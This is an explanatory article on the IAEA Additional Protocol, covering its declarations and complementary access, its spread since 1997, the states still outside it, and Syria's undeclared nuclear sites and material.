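# The Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards: how far it has spread and why some states stay out

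## What does the Additional Protocol add to ordinary safeguards?

The Additional Protocol is a legal agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activities. It supplements an older agreement that nearly every state has. Under that agreement, inspectors check that nuclear material in reactors, fuel plants and laboratories does not go into weapons. A state with the Protocol in force tells the IAEA about much more of its nuclear industry, including work that involves no uranium or plutonium, and inspectors may visit more places at short notice. Governments choose whether to accept it. By June 2026, 140 states had it in force alongside the older agreement, while several dozen others, including Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia, did not.

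### Ordinary safeguards

Article III of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every party without nuclear weapons to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept "safeguards", the accounting, inspection and analysis by which the agency verifies peaceful use. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under its first paragraph, a state accepts safeguards on all source or special fissionable material (mostly uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all its peaceful nuclear activities, which is why such an agreement is called a "comprehensive safeguards agreement". Individual agreements follow the model closely. The IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, which entered into force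 on 15 May 1974, has the text of Article III in its preamble.

Under ordinary safeguards, the state tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has, where it is and when it moves, and gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors compare those reports with the operator's records, count and weigh items, take samples, and leave cameras and seals to cover the time between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports figures from a video the agency showed at the symposium. According to these, inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

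Ordinary safeguards have gaps by design. Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so it largely excludes mines. Inside a plant, the IAEA is to follow the flow of material at "certain strategic points" under the model agreement, and routine inspectors have no general right to walk through the other buildings. Operators also usually know when to expect a visit. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, calls the inspections "hardly 'surprising'" and cites the notice periods in the model: at least a week for some early inspections and 24 hours for others. The slides overstate the point a little, since paragraph 84 of the model permits the agency to make some routine inspections without notice, though only at declared plants.

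A government that wanted a secret weapons programme would not declare the nuclear material it used. The IAEA must ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, but its inspectors' routine rights mainly cover what the state has declared. Iraq exploited this gap until 1991. In 1997 the agency's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) to close it.

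### What the Protocol adds

Much of the Protocol concerns paperwork. Article 2 sets out what a state must declare and Article 3 sets the timetable, as the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explains to the officials who fill in the forms. The first declaration falls due within 180 days of entry into force and most of it needs an update every year. It covers, among other things:

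- uranium mines and the plants that concentrate uranium or thorium ore, with their location, status and estimated annual capacity;
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, wherever the state funds, authorises or controls it;
- the manufacture of listed items, such as centrifuge rotor tubes, heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite, with the scale of each operation;
- exports of listed equipment, every three months, and imports when the IAEA asks for confirmation;
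- every building on a nuclear site, with its use and contents.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the United States Congress, a state must also submit its general plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years, once the government has approved them. The list of traded equipment includes items for enrichment, reprocessing and reactors. The IAEA can compare these declarations with each other and with outside evidence, which is useful because none of them proves anything alone. For example, a country that imports equipment for a process missing from both its research declaration and its ten-year plan would have to explain why.

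The Protocol also creates a new kind of visit, "complementary access". At nuclear sites, mines and concentration plants, inspectors may go anywhere to check that nothing undeclared is there, without needing prior suspicion. At a declared factory or laboratory without nuclear material, they may visit only to resolve a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it. The IAEA may also ask to take environmental samples at any other location it specifies in the country. It must normally give 24 hours' written notice, with reasons. The notice period drops to two hours when inspectors are already on a nuclear site for another inspection and want to see a different building.

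Environmental sampling means wiping surfaces with cotton cloth and analyzing the cloth in a laboratory. Working with uranium releases microscopic particles that are very hard to remove, and a mass spectrometer can measure how enriched a single particle is. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel is therefore a strong lead, though it may also have arrived on second-hand equipment. Inspectors could already take these swipes wherever an ordinary safeguards agreement gave them access, and the Protocol gives them access to more places.

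States insisted on limits to these rights. Under Article 4, the IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify the declarations, a phrase quoted in *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a course from the American national laboratory PNNL. The agency therefore has to choose which of the declared locations to visit. A state may arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment, to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, as long as inspectors can still do what they came for. State officials may accompany the inspectors throughout.

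### A workshop with no uranium

Suppose a small engineering firm on an industrial estate makes rotor tubes for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The firm has never had any uranium on its premises.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, a state does not have to report a workshop that holds no nuclear material, and inspectors have no routine right to enter it. If the IAEA notices the workshop in satellite images or trade records, it may ask the government about it. The government can answer, invite inspectors in as a courtesy, or decline.

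With the Protocol in force, the state must declare the workshop and the scale of its output. Suppose it declares 500 tubes a year, while the country's only enrichment plant installs 200. The agency can ask where the other 300 went. If the answer doesn't resolve the question, inspectors can request a visit on 24 hours' notice, look around, and examine production and shipping records. The records are far more useful here than swipe samples, because a building that has never held uranium has no uranium particles to find.

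A dishonest government might leave the workshop off its declaration. That would breach the Protocol, but the IAEA would first have to find out, from satellite images, a supplier's tip or a customs record. It could then name the building as a location for sampling. Clean swipes would show only that no uranium had been there. If the swipes didn't settle the agency's question, inspectors could look around and use radiation detectors, but at a place of this kind they would need the state's agreement for anything more, such as examining production records. If the government said it could not give access, it would have to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means. The Protocol makes a hidden supply chain riskier to run, but these limits on access leave gaps, as does the narrow list of manufacturing that states must report. The list covers rotor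 tubes and the assembly of centrifuges, so a state would not have to report a firm that made only bearings or motors for the same machines, unless the firm exported parts that the trade list includes.

### Why special inspections do not fill the gap

The IAEA could arguably have gone to the workshop without the Additional Protocol. Comprehensive safeguards agreements already provide for "special inspections", which the agency may seek when it considers the information available to it inadequate for its task. These inspections can cover undeclared locations, and inspectors do not have to begin with swipe samples. On paper, this power is in some respects stronger than the access the Additional Protocol provides.

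The IAEA has hardly ever used special inspections. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the agency, counted only two attempts, and only the one that the government wanted succeeded. In May 1992, Romania's new post-communist authorities asked the agency to verify plutonium experiments that the Ceausescu regime had not reported, and the director general reported the results that September. In 1993, the IAEA asked for a special inspection in North Korea, which refused the access the agency needed.

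The procedure partly explains this. The agency must first consult the state, and under the model agreement it obtains access to additional places only "in agreement with the State". United States regulations follow the same principle. They provide for special inspections at additional places where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American civilian plants, "finds access to be necessary" after an IAEA request. The United States is a nuclear-weapon state with a different kind of agreement, so its rules are only an illustration. When a state refuses, the Board of Governors can declare the access essential and urgent, and if the state continues to refuse, the matter may then go to the United Nations Security Council.

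All of that makes a request for a special inspection close to a public accusation. A director general who makes one needs strong evidence and a reliable majority on the Board, and the consultation gives the state time to clean up. A request for complementary access is much less accusatory, because the agency routinely makes such requests to states it has no reason to suspect. A state determined to cheat can refuse that request too, but it would then be breaking a specific promise to give access on 24 hours' notice, which is harder to disguise as a disagreement over whether the agency has enough information.

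### From Board approval to entry into force

None of these rights exists until the Protocol enters into force. The government first agrees on a text with the IAEA's staff, normally very close to the model. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors then approves it, and both sides sign. Next, the state completes whatever its own law requires, often a vote in parliament, and notifies the agency in writing. The Protocol enters into force on the day the agency receives this notice. Under Article 17, a state may instead choose to have it enter into force on signature, if its constitution permits.

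Each step can stall, and states at different stages are easy to confuse. According to the IAEA, in the twelve months to June 2025 the Board approved Protocols for Equatorial Guinea and Somalia, Nauru signed one, and only Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Timor-Leste brought theirs into force. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that Somalia and Guinea completed the process in 2026. A signature by itself gives inspectors no new access, so for their purposes a state that has signed but not ratified is in much the same position as one that has refused.

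Article 17 also lets a state declare, before ratifying, that it will apply the Protocol provisionally. Inspectors can then use the Protocol as if it were in force. This suits a government that wants to build confidence quickly while its parliament deliberates, but the arrangement is fragile. Iran applied the Protocol provisionally and later stopped.

### States with lighter or different obligations

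Many countries have no reactor and almost no nuclear material, so inspecting them regularly would waste money. Since 1974 the IAEA has offered them a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the duties in the comprehensive agreement. The Additional Protocol, despite its similar name, adds duties, and a state can have both.

The 1974 text of the small quantities protocol suspended even the initial report on a state's nuclear material, along with most of the IAEA's inspection rights, so the agency could do little to check that the state still qualified. In 2005 the Board judged the text a weakness in the system and approved a revised version, which restores the initial report and the right to inspect and excludes any state that has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one. Each state must consent to the change. By mid-2025 the IAEA counted 86 states with the revised text and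 13 still with the original. Saudi Arabia, whose nuclear plans no longer fit the arrangement, gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024, which brought its ordinary safeguards agreement into full operation, but without the Additional Protocol.

The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are not part of this scheme, because Article III does not require them to accept safeguards. Under their "voluntary offer agreements", each state lists facilities that the IAEA may inspect, the agency selects some of them, and the state can withdraw material. All five also have Additional Protocols, with differing obligations, but are not included in the count of 140. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular facilities and items.

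### What the IAEA concluded for 2025

Every year the IAEA issues a finding for each state, worded according to what its inspectors could check. The best result is the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the agency must find no sign that declared material has been diverted from peaceful use and no sign of undeclared material or activities. It makes the second judgement only where the Protocol is in force. The figures for 2025 come from Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news site's report on the agency's published statement, and the European Union gave the same numbers for states with the Protocol. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states that year, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements.

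| Type of state | Number | Finding for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol, evaluation still under way | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement, no Protocol | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
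| Original small quantities protocol | 11 | No conclusion |
| Iran | 1 | No conclusion for material previously declared at several facilities |
| Nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |

Iran's separate row is inferred by subtraction, since the other groups account for 181 of the 182 comprehensive agreements. *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, notes that the material in question includes Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Three more parties to the NPT had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of the year, and the IAEA could draw no conclusions about them.

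The total of 75 had not changed since 2024, when the IAEA first reached the broader conclusion for Morocco, thirteen years after Morocco's Protocol entered into force. The evaluation that follows entry into force can therefore take many years. The conclusion is also not permanent. For 2025 the agency was again unable to draw it for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from reaching some of the country's declared material, although the inspectors found no sign of proliferation.

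The IAEA draws the same conclusion about declared material for the 63 states still under evaluation and the 32 without the Protocol. It is also working towards a conclusion about undeclared activities in the 63, but it has too little access to reach one for the 32, however long they keep a clean record with declared material.

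## How fast has the Protocol spread since 1997?

The Board of Governors approved the model text in May 1997, and that December Australia became the first state to bring a Protocol into force. Adoption went slowly until 2004, when a group of European states joined together. It stayed fairly quick for the next eight years and then slowed sharply. The dates come from the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), a status list of Board approvals, signatures and entries into force up to 31 December 2024. Counting the entries gives this curve:

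| Period | Protocols entering into force | Average per year | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | 28 | 4 | 28 |
| 2004 | 23 | 23 | 51 |
| 2005–2012 | 66 | 8 | 117 |
| 2013–2024 | 26 | 2 | 143 |

The total of 143 includes the five nuclear-weapon states and India. The other 137 states have comprehensive safeguards agreements. At the end of 2024 they made up 73 percent of the 188 states without nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

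The shrinking number of states outside the Protocol explains only part of the slowdown. The figures here treat the 188 states as a fixed group, which is roughly right for the whole period. At the end of 2004, 139 of them had no Protocol in force, and 64 of those (46 percent) adopted one in the next eight years. At the end of 2012, 75 remained, and only 24 of them (32 percent) joined over the next twelve years. About 7 percent of the states still outside joined in a typical year of the first period, compared with about 3 percent in the second. The remaining states were evidently less willing or less able to join.

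Governments have also been signing fewer Protocols, so parliaments are not the only cause of the slowdown. Governments signed 48 between 2005 and 2012 but only 18 between 2013 and 2024, including a British replacement for an older Protocol. Nearly half of the Protocols that have entered into force since 2013 were signed before that year. That backlog is shrinking, and at the end of 2024 only twelve states had signed a Protocol but not brought it into force.

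The newcomers also have less for inspectors to look at. Of the 26 states listed under 2013–2024, only India and the United Kingdom operate nuclear power plants. A Protocol can still help inspectors find a hidden workshop in a state without such plants, but the recent growth has added little to what the IAEA can see of large nuclear industries.

### Two traps in the dates

Counting from the list dates some European states too late. The members of the European Union (EU) that have no nuclear weapons share one safeguards agreement and one Protocol with the IAEA. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which runs the EU's own nuclear inspections, is also a party to both. A country that joins the EU later accedes to the shared Protocol, and the list gives only the date of accession. Thirteen countries appear this way, from Estonia and Slovakia in December 2005 to Croatia in April 2017.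 Several of them had earlier national Protocols, so inspectors had wider access there before the listed dates.

The United Kingdom's date can also mislead. The country is listed under 31 December 2020, but an older edition, the IAEA's *AP status list*, gives 30 April 2004. The later date is when a new Protocol took effect, at 11 p.m., as Britain's transition out of the EU ended and it could no longer rely on the Euratom arrangements. Britain had already been in the system for the previous sixteen years.

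These dates make the early years look slower than they were. Counting all thirteen newer EU members and the United Kingdom as having Protocols in force by the end of 2004 would raise that year's total from 51 to 65. The next eight years would then have 54 entries into force instead of 66, or just under seven a year, and the last twelve would have 24, still two a year. This almost certainly overcorrects, because not all thirteen had a national Protocol in force by then, but the pace slows after 2012 with or without the correction.

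### The joint European entry of April 2004

Of the 23 Protocols listed for 2004, fourteen were for EU members and took effect on 30 April. (Uruguay's also took effect that day, by coincidence.) The United Kingdom began applying its Protocol the same day, so all fifteen countries then in the EU started together, one day before ten more joined. Without the fourteen EU Protocols on the list, 2004 would have had nine new ones, the same number as 2003.

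EU governments had already signed in September 1998, but the arrangement could take effect only once every member state and the European Commission had ratified it. Sweden was among the keenest supporters and had volunteered to test some of the new measures before 1997. It ratified in 2000 but had to wait until April 2004 for the Protocol to take effect, as the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority explains in its foreword to Rockwood's *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (2018). The jump in the curve therefore marks when the slowest party ratified, and is weak evidence of how attractive the Protocol had become in 2004.

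Joint entry delayed Sweden by four years, but it brought in every EU member. It also made the Protocol part of joining the EU. The original fifteen countries and the thirteen later members make up 28 of the 143 states on the list, about a fifth, though some of the thirteen would have had Protocols anyway.

### Entries since the end of 2024

Saint Vincent and the Grenadines brought its Protocol into force in the first half of 2025. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 144 states had Protocols in force on 30 June that year, 138 of them with comprehensive agreements. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, raising the number of Protocol states with comprehensive agreements to 140, the figure Japan's delegation cited at the Board's June meeting (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*,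 2026). The nuclear-weapon states and India bring the total to 146.

Most of the rise from 137 to 140 came from states that previously had no safeguards agreement at all. Timor-Leste brought a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol into force in September 2024. Guinea and Somalia did the same in 2026, as the European Union noted. Of the four states that adopted the Protocol between the start of 2024 and June 2026, only Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had been a holdout, meaning a state with a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol in force.

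### The IAEA's outreach

Because the Protocol is voluntary, the IAEA has to persuade states to adopt it. In 2000 its General Conference, the yearly meeting of member states, set out elements of a plan of action in resolution GC(44)/RES/19. The Conference called on the director general to do more, especially with states that have substantial nuclear activities. It also asked the agency and its members to give other states the expertise they need to conclude and carry out these agreements, and to coordinate better. The IAEA's staff have since turned this into a Plan of Action, which they update regularly.

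Much of the work is explaining the obligations to officials and helping them prepare. The agency comments on draft nuclear laws, trains the people who will fill in the declarations, and holds seminars for groups of countries. Its COMPASS programme helps governments build up the authorities that keep track of nuclear material. Some countries also help. Japan, for example, organises the "AP Friends Group" of states that promote the Protocol, and supports training through the Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network.

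Between July 2024 and June 2025, the IAEA visited Sierra Leone and took part in events that an outside partner held for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands. It also consulted representatives of an unspecified number of states in Geneva, New York and Vienna. None of the five named countries has a nuclear industry of any size, although the 2000 resolution gave priority to states with substantial nuclear activities. The agency may have discussed the Protocol with such states in its consultations, but its visible effort went to countries where the main obstacles are likely to be administrative.

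It is hard to tell how much this effort achieves. Guinea took part in one of the events and completed the process in 2026, but it had signed its Protocol in 2011. Sierra Leone signed in 2022 and received a visit, yet it had not brought its Protocol into force by June 2026. Somalia, which was not among the countries named, moved faster than either, going from Board approval to entry into force within two years. The IAEA also chooses which countries to help and may well pick those that already show interest, so even a perfect match between visits and ratifications would not prove that the visits caused them.

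### What outreach can change

Outreach can help most when a government has no objection to the Protocol but lacks the staff or laws to apply it. Rockwood asked twenty states that had adopted the Protocol, and Euratom, what applying it had required. The states ranged from those with extensive nuclear industries to those with almost no nuclear activity, and all reported difficulties and extra work, especially at the start. They had to change laws and regulations, train officials and plant operators, and find money and staff, more often outside the safeguards authority than within it. They could get help with much of this from IAEA courses and advisory missions, other governments and professional associations.

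The respondents thought the effort worthwhile. Almost all reported fewer IAEA visits after adopting the Protocol, and some mentioned better export controls and closer cooperation between their own agencies. The survey is good evidence about the burden of joining, but much weaker evidence that hearing about the benefits would change holdouts' minds, because every respondent had already joined. The Swedish regulator, which paid for the study, also hoped it would increase the number of signatories.

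The dates on the status list are consistent with the idea that administrative obstacles can delay a willing state for years. The Board approved Protocols for Bolivia and Ethiopia on the same day in September 2019, and both countries signed a week later. Ethiopia's entered into force on signature, but Bolivia's did not until December 2023. Timor-Leste took fifteen years after signing to bring its Protocol into force. Cabo Verde signed seventeen years after Board approval and brought its Protocol into force the same day. These histories don't suggest a dispute over the Protocol's content, but the dates cannot show whether the delay came from a shortage of lawyers, a crowded parliamentary calendar or a lack of interest, since a small country without reactors has little reason to hurry.

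States that object on principle present a different problem. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia are not on the list because the Board had not approved a Protocol for any of them by the end of 2024. Brazil, at least, does not need training in how to fill in a declaration. Its specialists were among those who helped the IAEA refine its method for working out how a state might acquire material for a weapon, including how long an undeclared plant would take to produce it.

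The agency also has little room to bargain with such states. The Board decided in 1997 that a Protocol to a comprehensive agreement must contain every measure in the model, so a state cannot accept the wider declarations and refuse the wider access for inspectors. The IAEA can adjust its help and its timetable, and inspectors can agree on managed access at a sensitive plant, but the agency cannot offer Brazil a Protocol with fewer measures or settle Egypt's complaint about Israel.

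Some states fit neither description neatly. Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia all signed in 2005 but had still not brought their Protocols into force at the end of 2024. A lack of staff might explain a few years of delay, but after nearly two decades, their governments more likely see no need to finish or prefer to hold ratification in reserve. Training alone won't persuade such a government to ratify, but a visit from the director general might, if the government also wanted something that ratification would help it get.

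### Why some states join sooner than others

There seems to be no published statistical study of which states adopt the Protocol and how quickly. The political scientist Nicholas Miller writes in Craig, Amadae and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-35* (2024) that scholars know much less about how states are persuaded to join the parts of the wider non-proliferation system than about whether that system works.

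The closest work is a conference paper by Karlas, *Why and when states adopt commitments on weapons of mass destruction*, which covers ratification of the five main global treaties on such weapons between 1963 and 2018. Karlas uses survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, to estimate how a state's characteristics change its chance of ratifying in each period if it has not already done so. He expects states that have or want a weapon to delay. He expects states to ratify faster if they are allied with a major power that supports the treaty, if they generally favour multilateral agreements, and if many of their neighbours have already ratified. He also expects an insecure environment to speed up ratification, which he admits is counterintuitive. These hypotheses concern global treaties and may not apply to the Protocol, which each state concludes with the IAEA and which gives inspectors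 new access to its territory.

Someone could do the same for the Protocol, since the IAEA publishes the dates. The study would have to count the joint European entry as one event instead of fifteen independent ones, and correct the later accession dates. It should also analyse signature and entry into force separately, because a government's decision to sign and its parliament's speed in ratifying probably have different causes.

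Until then, the best evidence comes from case studies. *Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement* (Gibbons 2022) examines decisions about the Protocol in Japan, Indonesia and Egypt. It is a chapter of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, in which Gibbons argues that American leadership is the main reason states accept non-proliferation commitments, and that how much persuasion they need depends on how close they are to the United States. Close partners tend to agree quickly after ordinary diplomacy. More distant states may need material benefits or a personal appeal from the White House, and hostile states face coercion, which often fails. Gibbons finds this explanation stronger than those based on security concerns, ideas of fairness or domestic politics.

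Gibbons's three cases fit her argument reasonably well, since Japan and Indonesia adopted the Protocol in 1999 and Egypt has refused. But three cases are too few to show how much closeness to Washington matters across 140 states. Among the other contributors to the roundtable, Miller thought that much of what Gibbons classes as diplomacy involved implicit threats, and Michal Onderco pointed out that she relies mainly on American documents and gives less attention to other promoters, such as the EU. Onderco's objection matters a good deal for the Protocol because many states adopted it through Euratom.

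Some dates on the status list are also hard to explain by closeness to Washington. Cuba brought its Protocol into force in June 2004, more than four years before the United States did. The Philippines, an American treaty ally, signed in 1997 but did not bring its Protocol into force until 2010. Indonesia took nine days from Board approval to entry into force, while Japan, a much closer partner, took more than a year. Some of this variation is only legal procedure, since Indonesia's Protocol took effect on signature and Japan's did not, so the speed of ratification is a poor measure of enthusiasm.

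Pressure from nuclear suppliers probably explains some decisions to join. The United Arab Emirates signed the Protocol in April 2009, while it was arranging nuclear cooperation with the United States, and brought it into force in December 2010. A country that wants to buy reactors has an extra reason to accept inspections. But the Emirates also wanted to reassure the world about its programme, and the dates don't show which motive mattered more.

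Political upheaval has had less predictable effects. Iraq, whose secret nuclear programme had prompted the Protocol, signed one in 2008, five years after the American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein. It brought the Protocol into force in 2012. Libya signed in March 2004 without any change of ruler, three months after Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programme, and brought its Protocol into force in 2006. Myanmar signed in September 2013, during a period of political opening, but had not ratified when the army seized power in 2021, and its Protocol was still not in force at the end of 2024. A state can sign within months of changing its policy, but the new policy has to last until the state finishes the legal work.

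## Which states are still outside it?

In mid-2025, 47 states that had joined the NPT without nuclear weapons had no Additional Protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia have since brought one into force, leaving 45. Neither figure includes North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. Thirty-three of the 45 have almost nothing to inspect. The other twelve include all those with a power reactor or an enrichment plant.

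### Sorting the 45

The grouping below starts from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2024), an inventory that shows which states have a small quantities protocol. It was last updated in May 2024 and has mistakes. It lists Côte d'Ivoire and Thailand as having only signed the Additional Protocol, but the IAEA's own list shows that they brought it into force in 2016 and 2017, respectively. The table follows the IAEA wherever the two disagree and includes changes since May 2024.

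| Group | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Not signed, ordinary safeguards in full operation | 7 | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka, Syria, Venezuela |
| Signed but not ratified, ordinary safeguards in full operation | 5 | Algeria, Belarus, Iran, Malaysia, Tunisia |
| Signed but not ratified, small quantities protocol | 6 | Kiribati, Laos, Myanmar, Nauru, Sierra Leone, Zambia |
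| Not signed, small quantities protocol in force or agreed | 27 | Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Bhutan, Brunei, Dominica, Equatorial Guinea, Grenada, Guyana, Lebanon, Maldives, Micronesia, Nepal, Oman, Palestine, Papua New Guinea, Qatar, Saint Lucia, Samoa, San Marino, Solomon Islands, Sudan, Suriname, Tonga, Trinidad and Tobago, Tuvalu, Yemen |

Guinea and Somalia account for the whole rise in the total over the year to June 2026, so none of the eleven signatories had ratified by then. The list of states that have not signed is less certain, because a state could have signed after mid-2025 without changing the total. Sri Lanka and Equatorial Guinea were the closest to signing, since the Board had already approved a Protocol for each, Sri Lanka's in September 2018.

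In mid-2025, neither Equatorial Guinea nor Micronesia had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, so they were not holdouts in the strict sense. The IAEA's year-end totals imply that one of them has since brought an agreement into force.

Eleven small states still had the original small quantities protocol at the end of 2025. For them, moving to the revised text is more urgent than adopting the Additional Protocol, and it would require much less of a small government.

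### Why a count of states misleads

The 45 states make up 24 percent of the 185 NPT parties without nuclear weapons. Their share of the nuclear industry depends heavily on which measure is used.

By a rough count for 2025, the states outside the protocol had eight power reactors: three in Argentina, two each in Belarus and Brazil, and one in Iran. All states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had about 150, including reactors shut for long repairs or waiting to restart, so only about 5 percent of these reactors were in states outside the protocol. Egypt will raise that share when it finishes the four reactors it is building at El Dabaa.

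At the start of 2025, six states without nuclear weapons had enrichment plants, and three of them (Argentina, Brazil and Iran) were outside the Protocol. The other three were Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The German and Dutch plants did nearly all of the enrichment in these six countries, so the holdouts' share of capacity was tiny. Capacity is a poor guide to risk, though, because a plant far too small to fuel one large power reactor could still make enough highly enriched uranium for several weapons a year.

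Nuclear material is harder to compare because the IAEA publishes totals by type of agreement, not by country. By the agency's measure, most of the material is plutonium in spent reactor fuel, so the holdouts' share is probably close to their share of reactors, or a little lower, since Iran began operating reactors only in 2011 and Belarus in 2020.

Inspectors would gain far more if Argentina, Belarus, Brazil and Iran joined than if all 33 small states did. Adding the 33 small states would raise coverage from 140 states to 173, or 94 percent, but all eight power reactors and all three enrichment programmes would still be outside. Adding the other four would raise coverage to just 78 percent of states, but it would then include every power reactor and enrichment plant in a state with a comprehensive agreement.

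### Algeria, Belarus, Malaysia and Venezuela

Algeria, Belarus and Malaysia have signed the Additional Protocol but not ratified it. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed an agreement must not undermine its purpose before ratifying it.

Algeria has two research reactors. The larger, a heavy-water reactor from China, caused alarm when it became public in 1991, because such reactors are well suited to making plutonium and Algeria had not yet joined the NPT. Algeria joined in 1995 and brought its comprehensive agreement into force in 1997. The Board approved its Protocol in September 2004, but the government did not sign until February 2018. The government could have signed without a ratification vote, so parliamentary delay does not explain those thirteen years. Algeria may share Egypt's objection that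 Israel's nuclear facilities are exempt from comparable inspection, but the dates alone don't establish whether this is why it has not ratified.

Belarus signed the Protocol in November 2005, six weeks after Board approval and long before it had any power reactors, but has not ratified it. It now has two reactors, both built by Russia, and since it can run them and account for their fuel, it can surely fill in the Protocol's declarations. The obstacle may be political. In December 2010 Belarus agreed with the United States to give up its stock of highly enriched uranium, but in August 2011 it suspended the arrangement in response to American sanctions. Its relations with Western governments have become much worse since then, and it may see ratification as a favour to them that it has no reason to grant. This is a guess from one episode, but it fits twenty years of inaction better than a shortage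 of trained officials does.

The Protocol would have covered a problem Malaysia has had. In October 2003, Western authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian engineering firm had made them for the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and said it had not known what they were for. The export reports required by the Protocol might have helped, but only if the government had known what the firm was selling.

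Malaysia signed the Additional Protocol in November 2005 but has not ratified it. It gave up its small quantities protocol in November 2018. Its main nuclear law dates from 1984, thirteen years before the IAEA's model protocol, and Malaysia would need legal powers to make private firms report their work and admit inspectors. The need for these powers is a real obstacle, but it hardly explains a delay of two decades.

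By mid-2025 Venezuela had not taken even the first step, which is to have the Board approve a Protocol. Its comprehensive agreement has been in force since March 1982. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, then-president Hugo Chávez shelved a plan to buy a Russian power reactor, and the country's only research reactor had closed in the 1990s. Venezuela has so little to declare that the Protocol would be easy to apply, and the lack of one hampers inspectors less there than in the other three states.

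### Syria

Syria's comprehensive agreement entered into force in May 1992. The IAEA (2026) lists it under a title that ends "(with Protocol)", but that phrase cannot refer to the Additional Protocol, whose model text appeared five years later.

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, that Israel believed was a secret reactor. Bashar al-Assad's government denied it was a reactor and cleared the site. IAEA staff visited the site in 2008 and did not return for eighteen years, according to Fayez and Dincel (2026). In June 2011 the IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

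The Protocol probably would not have changed much. Assad's government was already breaking its ordinary safeguards agreement by hiding the reactor, and would presumably have broken a second agreement to keep it hidden.

In 2024, shortly before Assad fell that December, the IAEA took samples at three places connected with the reactor and found a significant number of natural uranium particles at one of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised the agency unrestricted access.

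The biggest find came on 17 July 2026, when Syria told the IAEA about nuclear material at a site it had never declared. Foreign minister Asaad al-Shaibani presented this as Syria's own initiative, according to Hadawe's (2026) report for the state news agency, *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues*. L'Orient Today's *US negotiates secret deal over clandestine Syrian nuclear site, Axios reveals* relays a different account from American officials. They said that Israel and the United States had been discussing the site for more than a year, that Israel had threatened to bomb it, and that Syrian officials said they knew nothing of the material when Washington raised it. Syria did choose to declare the material, but apparently after another government had told it where the material was.

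Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, visited both sites in August. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear* (2026) reports that inspectors watched workers unearth 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them already made into fuel rods. Early press reports, cited in Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026), had described the material as yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate that is much further from use. The IAEA also established that the Assad government had hidden a plant that made the fuel and a place to store it. The reactor was a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated design like North Korea's at Yongbyon.

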